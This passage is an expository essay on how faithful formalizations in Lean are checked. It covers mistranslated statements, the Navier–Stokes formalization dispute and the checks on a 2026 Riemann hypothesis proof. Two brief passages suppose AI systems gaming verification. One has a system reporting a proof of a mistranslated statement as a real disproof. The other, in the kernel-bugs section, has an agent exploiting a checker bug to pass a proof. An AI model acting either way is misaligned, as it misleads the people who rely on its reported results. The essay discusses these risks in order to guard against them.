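theorem subtract : (3 : Nat) - 5 = 0 := rfl
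theorem divide : (1 : ℝ) / 0 = 0 := div_zero 1
```

The first theorem is about every natural number that is both less than 3 and greater than 5. No such number exists, so the theorem is true, and it would be true with any other conclusion. Mathematicians call such a statement vacuous.

Contradictory conditions are easy to see side by side, but they may be hidden in a definition. DeDeo and Duede describe an early attempt to formalize quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about prime numbers, in Isabelle. The formal proof followed the informal one, but no number satisfied its definition of "prime", so the checked theorem did not apply to any number.

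The second theorem follows from how Lean defines subtraction. Subtracting one natural number from another must give a natural number, so Lean returns 0 when the result would otherwise be negative. The equation (a − b) + b = a, which is always true on paper, is therefore false for natural numbers in Lean when a = 3 and b = 5, because 3 − 5 is 0 and adding 5 gives 5. A translator can avoid the problem by using integers, which include negative numbers.

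The third causes no contradiction, though it may look like the error in the puzzle that "proves" 2 = 1. Lean's functions have to return a value for every input of the right type, so Mathlib defines division by zero to give 0. The rule for cancelling still requires a proof that the divisor isn't zero. In the puzzle, both sides of line 4 are 0, so dividing them by x − y gives 0 = 0, not x + y = y. However, this convention can change the meaning of a statement. "Some real number x satisfies 1/x = 0" is false on paper, but it can be proved in Lean by taking x = 0.

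| Expression | On paper | In Lean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 − 5, with natural numbers | Not a natural number | 0 |
| 3/2, with natural numbers | Not a natural number | 1 |
| 1/0, with real numbers | Undefined | 0 |
| The smallest member of an empty set of natural numbers | Doesn't exist | 0 |

Bastounis and colleagues use the last row to build a subtler example. In simplified form, let n be the smallest natural number that isn't the sum of two natural numbers, and let r = 1/(n + 1). Then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is correct, but n doesn't exist, because every natural number is the sum of itself and 0. Lean sets n to 0 and r to 1 and accepts the theorem, whereas a careful human reader would object that r is undefined.

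A mistranslation can also turn a true theorem into a false statement. Fermat's Last Theorem is that for n greater than 2, no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. As *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* points out, this assumes that the natural numbers start at 1. In Lean they start at 0, so if the translator forgets to exclude zero, the formal statement is false because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. An AI system could then produce a machine-checked disproof of the formal statement and report it as a disproof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

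### How often it happens in practice

Experts make these mistakes too. *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (Tao, 2026) describes one from a project on prime numbers in January. The project needed a formal proof of an inequality, and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof quickly supplied one. But the formal statement divided natural numbers instead of real numbers, so the exponent in n^(3/2) was rounded down to 1. For n = 100, this gives 100 instead of 1,000. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, had translated the statement, and Tao thought he was probably at fault for not reviewing the translation carefully enough.

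In the spring of 2026, Meta claimed a much larger translation, of 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users' reactions. Jack McCarthy looked at one book, in which Meta reported formalizing 56% of the target statements, and concluded that none of them was accurate. Brian Nugent found that in algebraic geometry, the results the system had proved were the ones already in Mathlib.

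These were forum comments about particular books, not a systematic audit, so they don't give an error rate for all 45,000 declarations. They do show that a library can compile in full and still misrepresent a whole textbook. Meta had AI systems check whether the translations were faithful, but those systems missed errors that experienced Lean users quickly found.

The Moonshine project shows how hard it can be to check a formal statement, even when nobody suspects a mistake. Its final statement is only two lines long, but to understand it, a reader has to know how the libraries define the Monster, the j-function, the algebraic object and its symmetries, and each of those definitions depends on others. Guu contrasts this with Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement needs only positive integers, addition, powers and equality. A reader can check that statement in a few minutes, although the proof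 is 13 million lines long.

The formal version of a theorem can also contain less than its name suggests. While Guu was writing, one of the two libraries released its own Moonshine results, including a version of John Conway and Simon Norton's 1979 conjecture. The formal version states that suitable groups exist but doesn't identify them as the ones Conway and Norton specified. It also uses a nonstandard definition of a key property, which has been proved equivalent to the usual one only on paper. Guu states these limits, but someone who read only the announcement would not know about them.

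### Ways to check a statement, and their limits

The obvious remedy is to read the statement and every definition it uses. This works well when the chain of definitions is short, but it takes much longer for a theorem like Moonshine. The conditions need as much attention as the conclusion. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026), for example, is about the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force. Lean checked all its implications, and they use only the three standard axioms, but the Lean library contains no formal version of the equations. Its theorems are about sequences and functions of time, and the facts about fluids appear only as conditions. The paper explains this clearly, but the list of axioms would not have shown it, because a theorem's conditions are part of its statement and are not listed as axioms.

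Readers can save effort by relying on established definitions. Thousands of theorems in Mathlib use its definition of a prime number, and a serious mistake in that definition would probably have made some of them impossible to prove. A new definition that an AI system wrote for a single project hasn't been tested in this way. But a standard definition can still be the wrong one for a given theorem. For example, Lean's ordinary division of natural numbers works as intended, but it was the wrong division for Tao's inequality.

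Established libraries also change. Guu warns that an update can alter a definition while everything that depends on it still compiles, so readers who checked the old version have to check again or trust the library's maintainers. A project can avoid this by keeping the old version, but then it misses any corrections. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* also raises the possibility that someone could sabotage Mathlib by subtly manipulating a key definition. Guu concludes that mathematicians will again have to trust people, namely the maintainers who review what the definitions mean.

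Another remedy is to test a definition by proving things that should follow from it. Trying to prove that 7 is prime would have immediately exposed the problem with the Isabelle definition. For a theorem with several conditions, one can prove that at least one example satisfies all of them, which rules out a vacuous statement. For Tao's inequality, calculating the term at n = 4 would have given 4 instead of 8.

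Tests find only the errors they happen to cover. Guu imagines a library that defines "prime" as "prime and greater than 3". Under this definition, 5 and 7 are prime and 9 isn't, so three reasonable tests would pass. Someone could then use the library to prove that every prime leaves remainder 1 or 5 when divided by 6, which is false for 2 and 3. Only a test on 2 or 3 would reveal the error in the definition. A leader of the Sphere Packing project, which formalized work on the densest arrangement of balls in eight dimensions, told DeDeo and Duede that testing definitions is "certainly not foolproof" and that some errors appear only when someone tries something very bizarre or very deep.

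A second party can also write the formal statement, as Lean's guidance recommends, so that the AI system proving it can't make it easier. This doesn't help if the second party gets the statement wrong. In Tao's case, Copilot wrote the statement and AlphaProof proved it, but the error was already there when AlphaProof received it.

It would be safer to have two people formalize the theorem separately and then try to prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. If one had used natural-number division and the other real division, the proof would probably fail, which would expose the difference. Both people could still misunderstand the theorem in the same way. The method also takes more human time, but most of it would go into writing one extra statement, because autoformalization has made equivalence easy to prove.

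Translating the Lean statement back into English can help a reader who doesn't know Lean. However, an AI system that mistranslates the theorem into Lean may make the matching mistake when translating it back. Bastounis and colleagues point out that someone would also have to check the back-translation.

### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes formalization

A formal statement can match the informal theorem even when the two proofs differ. Bastounis and colleagues showed this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. They gave ChatGPT a "proof" that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for a translation into Lean. That factorization is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 while the expression equals 1. ChatGPT found the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof, so Lean verified the theorem but not the proof they had submitted.

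Bastounis and colleagues then looked for such differences in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which had announced a written proof and a formalization in Lean. With help from ChatGPT and a lot of manual checking, they found two places where the Lean code didn't match the paper.

One is Lemma 8.6, about a smooth function F on a square whose opposite edges are joined. The lemma concerns an operation that undoes differentiation in a fixed direction. In the paper, a bound on the first m derivatives of the result needs m + 4 derivatives of F, but the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5. The reason is a difference in how the two proofs add up an infinite series:

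1. Write F as a sum of waves. If F has r bounded derivatives, the wave with frequency k has size at most about 1/|k|^r.
2. Undoing the differentiation can multiply this by |k|, and taking m derivatives can multiply it by |k|^m.
3. With r = m + 4, the terms shrink like 1/|k|³. With r = m + 5, they shrink like 1/|k|⁴.
4. In two dimensions, the sum over all frequencies is finite for any power greater than 2.

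Both counts therefore seem to work, and since F is smooth, the Lean proof can always use one more derivative. But the Lean theorem is weaker than the paper's lemma, so it doesn't verify that lemma.

The other mismatch is larger. In a proof that two solutions must be identical, the paper bounds a certain integral by

(C/R) × [(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4)B^(3/4)],

and the Lean code bounds it by

C × [(B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4)B^(3/4)].

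Here C is a constant, R is the size of a region, B measures how large the difference between the solutions is in that region, and A measures how steeply that difference varies. The last terms agree once the first formula is multiplied out, but only the Lean bound involves A. The paper bounds B in terms of A, but removing A from the Lean bound would require bounding A in terms of B. The Lean proof also uses different inequalities from the paper's and splits the integral differently.

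Bastounis and colleagues conclude that Lean has not confirmed the written proof and that it needs the same peer review as any other paper. They do not claim that the proof is wrong. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that OpenAI confirmed the mismatch and that the team had needed two weeks of detailed checking to find it. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), written after 29 October, OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Anders Hansen, one of the three critics, says in the same article that he thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem.

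The two sides therefore disagree less than the preprint's title suggests. In its code repository, OpenAI promises formalizations of the "results" in the paper, and a different proof of the same theorem would satisfy that promise. But most readers would assume that a paper released with Lean code had been checked line by line, and this one had not.

The paper itself was still under review in the autumn. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, said on 11 September that the problem "has apparently been settled" and that it would not hurry its evaluation. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct but found it very hard to read. The result covers only the versions of the problem in which an outside force drives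 the fluid. The versions without a force remain open, so the headline "Navier–Stokes solved" overstates the result.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue theoretically that faithful autoformalization is harder than any computational problem. Their proof uses an infinite family of texts like the one about r, where a translator has to know whether a number exists before deciding whether the text makes sense. No program can decide this correctly for every text in the family, even if it can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops. This rules out a perfect translator for all possible mathematics, but it doesn't show that a system must fail on ordinary papers, where mathematicians normally prove that the objects they define exist. Tao's and Meta's errors had much simpler causes.

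### The correspondence problem

DeDeo and Duede argue that the standard view of proof, which Avigad defends, leaves out what it means for a formal proof to correspond to an informal one. They distinguish a thin reading, on which any formal proof of the same theorem corresponds to the informal proof, from a thick reading, on which the formal proof must follow the informal proof's argument.

They explain the difference with a theorem that has two informal proofs. Mathematicians already trust the first, which is long and clumsy. The second is short, joins ideas from several fields, and may or may not work. Suppose someone formalizes the theorem to find out whether the second proof works. If any formal proof counts, the result shows only that the theorem is true, which mathematicians already knew from the first proof. Testing the new idea requires a formal proof that uses it.

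DeDeo and Duede divide the thick reading into two requirements. The first, statement fidelity, is that the formal statement adequately represents the theorem. The second is that the formal proof tracks the informal one, so that each informal step matches one or more formal steps and depends on the same earlier claims. The Isabelle proof about nonexistent primes tracked its original, but its formal statement did not adequately represent the theorem. OpenAI's Lean proof fails to track the paper in at least two places, even if its final statement is right.

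Whether a formal proof tracks the informal one can be a matter of judgment. A formal version of the disputed proof that there is no largest prime could either avoid the claim that M is prime or justify it as the generous reader did. Lean would accept both versions, so checking them in Lean can't settle which one is a fair expansion of the informal proof.

DeDeo and Duede think formalization projects are right to focus on representation, because the statement is usually short enough to read, while the proof may not be. Tactics make tracking even harder, since a powerful one may complete several steps in a way no person would recognize.

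How much tracking matters depends on what the reader wants to do. An engineer or mathematician who needs only the final theorem can rely on any formal proof of a faithful statement. Someone who wants to cite Lemma 8.6, or adapt the paper's method to another equation, is using a part that Lean hasn't checked. OpenAI could close much of this gap by formally stating every numbered result exactly as the paper prints it and having its agents prove each one. Lean would then have checked the results that other mathematicians are most likely to cite, but a person would still need to check the arguments between them.

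## How far a checker can be trusted, and the Riemann hypothesis proof of 2026

A file that appears to pass Lean's check may fail to prove its theorem even when the formal statement is correct. Its author may have added an axiom that assumes the hard part of the argument, or left a placeholder in one of the lemmas. A calculation may depend on a compiled program whose output the kernel accepted without checking. The source files may interfere with the way Lean processes them. The kernel may also have a bug.

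Placeholders are probably the most common of these problems. One audit rejected 19 of 44 proofs because they contained placeholders, even though all 44 had compiled.

Some claimed proofs don't even compile. In an April 2025 post in the Zulip Chat Archive, someone presented a Lean formalization of the Riemann hypothesis after a year of work. The post had check marks beside "No sorry" and a claim that everything compiled, though its author invited people to break it and did not say it was final. Other users found that the project would not build. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a page for people in this position, lists questions such as whether the whole project compiles and whether Lean is checking the proof at all. These are separate questions because a project can compile without errors while leaving out the file that contains the proof. The page's instructions also include fixing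 the exact versions of Lean and its libraries so that other people can compile the same code.

Most of these failures are easy to detect. Added axioms, placeholders and compiled calculations all appear in the list of axioms a theorem depends on. Source files can interfere with the check, so people check an exported copy of the proof, which is plain data and can't run programs. Neither measure helps against a bug in the kernel.

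### Bugs in the kernel

Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that for many years people found very few bugs in Lean's kernel that could have let a false proof through. When AI models became good at finding bugs in 2026, people briefly found many more in Lean's kernel, in other programs that check Lean proofs and in other proof assistants.

A bug in a checker's kernel casts doubt only on the proofs that use the faulty part. After fixing the bug, developers can run old proofs through the corrected kernel to see whether any fail.

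The greater worry was that an AI system told to prove a hard theorem might exploit a bug instead, if that was easier. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless someone had asked it to, and he dismissed the apparent cases as publicity stunts. He works on Lean, so he is well placed to know but also has a stake in the answer. He would have no way to see an exploit that worked perfectly. But such an exploit would have to work on every checker that people tried, and by late 2026 a collection called the Lean Kernel Arena had 36 of them.

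### What a second checker adds

Suppose four checkers each pass a certain false proof with probability 0.01. If their errors are independent, the chance that all four pass it is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million.

Now suppose that the four programs share a flaw that lets through one false proof in 1,000, and that each program still passes 1% of false proofs overall. The chance that all four accept a false proof is

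c + (1 − c)q⁴,

where c = 0.001 is the chance that the shared flaw lets the proof through, and q, about 0.009, is the chance that one checker passes it for some other reason. The part with q⁴ is smaller than one in 100 million, so the total is almost exactly one in 1,000. More checkers with the same flaw can't reduce it any further.

| Number of checkers | Chance that all accept a false proof, with independent errors | The same chance, with a shared flaw |
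|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 925 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 8 | 1 in 10 quadrillion | About 1 in 1,000 |

The difference matters most for claims that are unlikely to begin with. Maier (2026) remarks in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and that almost all of them are wrong. If one claimed proof in 1,000 is right, and the checkers accept every correct proof, then a proof accepted by one checker has about a 9% chance of being correct. After four independent checkers accept it, the chance is 99.999%. If the four checkers have the shared flaw, the chance is 50%.

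These error rates are invented, real checkers are surely much better, and almost none of the yearly claims come as Lean code that compiles. Still, the calculation shows why people who check proofs care more about how their programs differ than how many they have.

Hindustan Times gives the usual argument for using several checkers: people have written versions of the kernel in different programming languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. This argument holds for coding mistakes, but not if two programmers misread the same rule or copied the same idea from the official kernel, or if Lean's rules themselves allow a contradiction.

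### A checker with its own proof

For this reason, Lean's developers wanted a verified checker, one that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. Mario Carneiro had been working towards this for several years with his checker lean4lean, but had not published a finished proof. Breitner, who was on leave at the time, looked for a faster route.

On 30 July he described to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, a checker that would justify every step it took in terms of ordinary sets. The idea goes roughly like this:

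1. Give every Lean type a set as its meaning, and every expression of that type a member of the set. A true statement gets a set with a member, and a false statement gets the empty set.
2. Whenever the checker decides that an expression e has type t, prove that e's meaning belongs to t's set.
3. Whenever the checker replaces one expression with another, prove that both have the same meaning.
4. If the checker accepts a proof of a statement, the statement's set therefore has a member. The empty set has none, so the statement isn't false.

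The program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but producing all these small proofs made it too slow, so Breitner gave it up. His later checker, con-leche, has one proof about the whole program, so each run doesn't need a separate justification. Another checker, con-ron, also has such a proof.

A verified checker rules out the most worrying shared flaw, a contradiction in Lean's rules, but only if set theory is consistent. Some assumption of this kind has to remain, since Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system strong enough for ordinary mathematics can't prove its own consistency. The user also relies on the computer and on the compiler that turned the checker into a program the computer can run.

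### The statement that Alpöge had to prove

Con-leche was new when Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced his proof on 20 November. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For s greater than 1, it is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Euler's sum of the inverse squares is ζ(2). In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended the function ζ to all complex numbers except 1, where it has no value. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. He hypothesized that every other zero has real part 1/2.

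The positions of the zeros determine how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the standard estimate, the logarithmic integral, is about 130 too high. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the hypothesis is true, the error in the estimate for primes up to x stays within an explicit limit that grows only slightly faster than the square root of x. At a million, this limit is about 550.

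In Mathlib, the Riemann hypothesis is the statement that every complex number s with ζ(s) = 0 has real part 1/2, unless s is 1 or s is −2(n + 1) for some natural number n. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the formula uses n + 1 to make the excluded values begin at −2. Lean also has to give ζ(1) some value, as it does for 1/0, and excluding s = 1 prevents that arbitrary value from affecting the theorem.

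This statement was in Mathlib well before Alpöge needed it. Neither Alpöge nor Claude wrote it, so they couldn't have made it easier to prove. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean (2025)* describes the work behind it, which also produced a formal proof of Dirichlet's theorem that suitable arithmetic progressions contain infinitely many primes. That proof also tested the definitions. To check the statement, a reader needs to know how Mathlib defines complex numbers and the zeta function, and many people have already used both definitions.

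### What Alpöge released

Alpöge worked with an internal version of Claude from 6 October to 16 November, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). The breakthrough came on 15 November. On 20 November he put a four-page note on his website, with links to fourteen compressed archives but no conventional paper. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) puts the proof at 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files.

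The code proves five main theorems. One is the Riemann hypothesis, and another is the same statement for all Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in arithmetic progressions. People call this the generalized Riemann hypothesis, although that name sometimes covers more functions than Alpöge's theorem does.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis (2026)*, an independent guide to the code, divides the argument into one very hard estimate and two steps that mathematicians understand well. In simplified form:

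1. Show that suitable weighted sums over the primes up to x exceed their expected value by little more than √x, throughout stretches from Y to Y^(3/2) with Y as large as anyone likes.
2. Show that a zero with real part greater than 1/2 would push the sums over that limit somewhere in such a stretch. There is therefore no such zero.
3. Use a known symmetry of the zeta function. Apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, a zero to the left of 1/2 would have a mirror image to the right, so there are none on the left either.

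The guide's author took the estimate as an explicit assumption and checked separately that the hypothesis follows from it. Almost all the new mathematics is in the estimate, and readers depend on the check of the complete proof for that part.

### The checks of 20 November

Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran the most thorough published set of checks. He had recorded the following results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) by 22:05 UTC on the day of the announcement.

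| Check | Problem it could expose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | Missing or broken code | No errors |
| List the axioms behind the five theorems | Added axioms, placeholders, compiled calculations | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Compare the Mathlib files with the official copies | An altered definition | All 8,322 identical |
| Run every file through Lean's kernel again | Results that had bypassed the kernel | No rejections |
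| Run nanoda, a checker written in Rust, on the exported proof | A bug in Lean's kernel | Accepted in about 28 minutes |
| Run con-leche on the exported proof | A bug in the kernel or a flaw in Lean's rules | Accepted in a little over 3 minutes |
| Run lean4lean on the compiled files | A bug in Lean's kernel | Accepted all of them |
| Compare the five theorems with the intended statements | A proof of something else | All five match |

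Sutherland compared the statements using a separate file that imports only Mathlib and states the five theorems, with placeholders for the proofs. Con-leche then confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly those five statements. If a definition had been changed somewhere in the 17 million lines, it would have shown up as a mismatch.

Two entries in Sutherland's log record checkers stopping without a verdict, which is what a checker should do when it can't handle part of a proof. Lean4lean initially stopped on five files because their long calculations exceeded its default step limit, and it accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with the latest release of Lean didn't support one kind of definition that the proof uses. A newer version of con-leche did, and it accepted the whole proof.

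The checks took surprisingly little computation. Nanoda, running on 80 processor threads, used about 37 thread-hours in total, and con-leche, running on 64, used about 3.5. By comparison, one set of inequalities in the formal proof of Kepler's conjecture had needed about 5,000 processor hours. Sutherland published the exported proof, about 62 gigabytes when unpacked, with instructions for repeating the checks. Con-leche needs about 50 gigabytes of memory, more than a typical laptop has but an amount a university department could easily provide.

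Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a programming assistant made by Anthropic, the company whose result he was testing. This would be a serious weakness if readers had only his report, but he also published the logs and digital fingerprints of the files, and anyone can run the same checkers without Claude. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code themselves.

### The statement of 21 November

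On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof. Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library, endorsed the announcement. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints it in full. The signatories applied four criteria from a 12 November post on Kevin Buzzard's blog: the statement is correct, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid.

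The criteria were public eight days before the proof, so nobody could suspect the two communities of choosing tests that this proof would pass.

They certified the statement because experts in Lean and number theory had already examined Mathlib's definition. They cited con-leche and a second tool, comparator, to show that the statement and theorem matched. They said that Lean's kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers by outside programmers had checked the exported proof. Sutherland's log from the previous evening showed no acceptance from con-ron, so somebody had presumably run a newer version since.

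*Гипотеза Римана (2026)* reports that two of Sutherland's own runs were unfinished on 22 November. In one, Lean's kernel was checking the whole exported proof on a single thread, and the other was a complete run of comparator. It is unclear how either ended, but their results matter little because Lean's kernel had already accepted every file separately, nanoda and con-leche had accepted the whole export, and comparator had passed its comparison of the statements before the slower part began. The communities had listed Lean's kernel a day earlier, so someone else may have finished that run first.

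For a bug to make the proof wrong, checking programs written by different people would all have to accept the same false step, and one of those programs has been proved unable to do so. The newsletter Understanding AI concluded that the proof could be wrong only if all the programs had unnoticed bugs at the same time, which makes an error sound slightly more likely than it is, because most large programs have unnoticed bugs. The remaining possibilities are a mistake in Mathlib's definitions that number theorists have overlooked, or a contradiction in set theory, which would be a far bigger event than a wrong proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

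### Shorter versions and an extension

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two shorter versions they had produced with Claude. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), one has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be easier to read, while the other has about 76,000. The shorter one proves the same theorems in less than half a percent of the original length. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, finished checking it on 26 November, and the checking programs he used found no errors. Sutherland's checks also succeeded.

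The rewrites are useful evidence against a kernel bug. If the original had passed because one strange expression triggered a bug, a version with more than 99% of the code removed would probably have lost that expression. The rewrites aren't fully independent evidence, since the same company and AI system produced them from the same argument.

According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, people also tested the result by using a computer to verify some of its specific consequences for the distribution of primes. Such a test can expose a badly chosen definition, because the consequences are about ordinary prime numbers, so a reader can recognize them. By the end of November, critics had raised points of terminology and made some technical comments, but nobody had documented a serious error.

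Someone still has to read the list of axioms, as an extension announced on 29 November shows. The company Axiom said it had extended the method to the zeta functions of certain larger number systems. An independent check published the next day confirmed that the code compiles and that it uses three extra axioms, all declared by Axiom. Each stands for a published theorem that Axiom cited but did not formalize. Alpöge's original proof uses no axioms of this kind. Somebody now has to confirm that Axiom's three match the published theorems exactly, because if one is slightly too strong, the extension may be false.

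### What mathematicians believed before and after

Most number theorists already believed the hypothesis was true, but they were surprised that it was proved so soon. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Terence Tao had recently speculated that a proof with AI assistance might come in 2050. It also reports that experienced forecasters had put the chance of another Millennium Prize problem being solved by the end of 2026 at 10%. The Clay Mathematics Institute set a prize of $1 million for each of the seven Millennium problems, which include Navier–Stokes.

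On 6 October, OpenAI had released manuscripts that included a large step towards this result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, under which the zeros of the zeta function lie at least a fixed distance from the line with real part 1. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times (*AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*) that he had never expected to see even that in his lifetime, and that the new result on the Riemann hypothesis itself was "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

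Before the two communities had announced their verdict, his Oxford colleague James Maynard, a Fields medallist, said he was "98 or 99 percent certain", according to a New York Times report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* Nobody had read the proof, and a day earlier few people would have expected one, so almost all of his confidence came from Lean and from Alpöge's reputation as a serious number theorist. He cautioned that one has to make sure a Lean proof proves the intended theorem.

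The comparison with Mathlib's statement addressed that doubt. If someone started out 98% confident in the proof, and the checks of 20 and 21 November would have let through one wrong proof in 1,000, the odds that the proof was correct would rise from 49 to 1 to 49,000 to 1, a probability of 99.998%. Even with the pessimistic assumption of a shared flaw, a reader who trusted Lean as much as Maynard did had very little reason left to doubt the proof.

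Maynard later called himself "super excited" about the solution, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He was a little disappointed, though, that an AI system had produced the argument and that no person fully understood it yet.

Alpöge gave people an unnecessary reason to hesitate when he mentioned in his note a written version of more than 250,000 pages, a figure that newspapers repeated. On 23 November he apologized and said he had been joking. The joke didn't affect the checks, which don't use anything the author says about the proof, but a referee relying on his word would have had more to reconsider.

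### Anthropic's interest in the result

Anthropic held the largest initial public offering in history on 19 November, and Alpöge announced his proof the next day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), citing the Associated Press, reports that he had messaged the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to ask whether he could announce it, because the company was about to list its shares. Anthropic was also competing with OpenAI in mathematics. Alpöge was working on a rival Navier–Stokes project when OpenAI announced its solution in September. He and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on those equations on the same day as his Riemann proof.

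A company in Anthropic's position has a strong motive to exaggerate, but that doesn't cast doubt on the theorem, because the people who checked it didn't have to believe anything Anthropic told them. This is an advantage over OpenAI's unformalized manuscripts, whose readers depend partly on OpenAI's internal review.

The checks don't cover how the proof was produced. Alpöge has said that he pointed the work in the right direction and that Claude then "far outpaced" him, and Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Menow's *Claude face à Riemann* points out that the published documents give no procedure that an ordinary Claude subscriber could use to reproduce the work. To judge how much the AI system did on its own, outsiders would need the conversations, the failed attempts and the cost.

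### Masullo's unfinished proof

Alessandro Masullo, a mathematician in Rome without a company's backing, had also spent almost 12 years on a proof, without using AI. He had shown drafts to other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Hours after the announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford made Masullo's work public. The manuscript is 940 pages long, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

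Masullo said the paper was "in no way in a state that is fit for submission or dissemination" and that he knew of many imperfections. Brian Conrad, also of Stanford, found the argument credible and without major gaps, and said it takes a completely different approach from Alpöge's. Conrad is an expert in number theory, but he supervised Masullo's doctorate, so he isn't a neutral judge.

| | Alpöge and Claude | Masullo |
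|---|---|---|
| Time spent | About six weeks | Almost 12 years |
| Form | 17 million lines of Lean | A draft of about 940 pages |
| Checked by | Several programs, within a day | A few mathematicians, over months |
| State in late November | Complete | Unfinished by the author's account |
| Main reason to believe it | The checkers and Mathlib's statement | The judgment of expert readers |

Twelve referees spent about four years on Thomas Hales's much shorter manuscript and couldn't certify it, so Masullo may wait a long time for his to be certified. Alpöge's result doesn't help him much, because it establishes that his conclusion is true but not that his steps are valid.

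According to Conrad, Masullo avoided AI partly because he feared a system might use his ideas without crediting him. The same fear could keep other mathematicians from using AI to formalize unpublished work, although formalization would be the quickest way to settle whether a 940-page argument is right. Conrad also called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand.

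### The Clay Institute

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet decided whether to award Alpöge the prize. Its website still listed the hypothesis as "Unsolved" on 22 November, the day after the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the rules require a solution to appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years to pass, and mathematicians around the world to accept it.

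Martin Bridson, the institute's president, said the announcement was "of historic significance" but noted that the institute wrote its rules "in a pre-AI era". The rule about publication is hard to apply to a proof that exists mainly as code, because journals normally expect a paper that a referee can read. Even if Alpöge published such a paper in January 2027, the institute could not consider awarding the prize before January 2029.

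The waiting period makes sense for informal proofs, because readers can overlook an error for years, as they did with Kempe's. A formal proof that several checkers have accepted is much less likely to contain such an error, so waiting two more years would add little confidence that the theorem is true. The wait would give mathematicians time to work out who contributed what, which the institute must know before it decides whom to pay.

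## What a checked proof leaves out: understanding and explanation

The Clay Institute's waiting period could also give mathematicians time to find out why the Riemann hypothesis is true. Kambhamettu and colleagues used a small theorem in their study of proof reading that shows how knowing why a theorem is true differs from knowing that it is true. The product of four consecutive whole numbers, plus 1, is always a perfect square. For example, 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 + 1 = 25 = 5².

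One way to prove this is to multiply everything out:

n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 = n⁴ + 6n³ + 11n² + 6n + 1 = (n² + 3n + 1)²

Anyone can check this by expanding the square on the right, but the match looks like a coincidence. Pairing the numbers removes the mystery:

1. Multiply the outer two: n(n + 3) = n² + 3n. Call this p.
2. Multiply the inner two: (n + 1)(n + 2) = n² + 3n + 2 = p + 2.
3. The whole expression is therefore p(p + 2) + 1 = p² + 2p + 1 = (p + 1)².

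The square appears because the two products always differ by 2. A reader who sees this can also solve the problem for four numbers that go up in steps of 2, where the products differ by 8 and the number to add is 16 instead of 1. For example, 1 × 3 × 5 × 7 + 16 = 121 = 11². The expansion and the pairing prove the original theorem equally well, but only the pairing shows how to adapt the proof when the problem changes.

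*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) describes proof as how mathematicians validate discoveries, but the history it recounts suggests that they want more than validation. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved that no formula using roots solves every equation of degree five. Évariste Galois later explained which equations can be solved with roots (x⁵ = 2 can, x⁵ − x − 1 = 0 cannot). Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, while Galois's framework transformed algebra.

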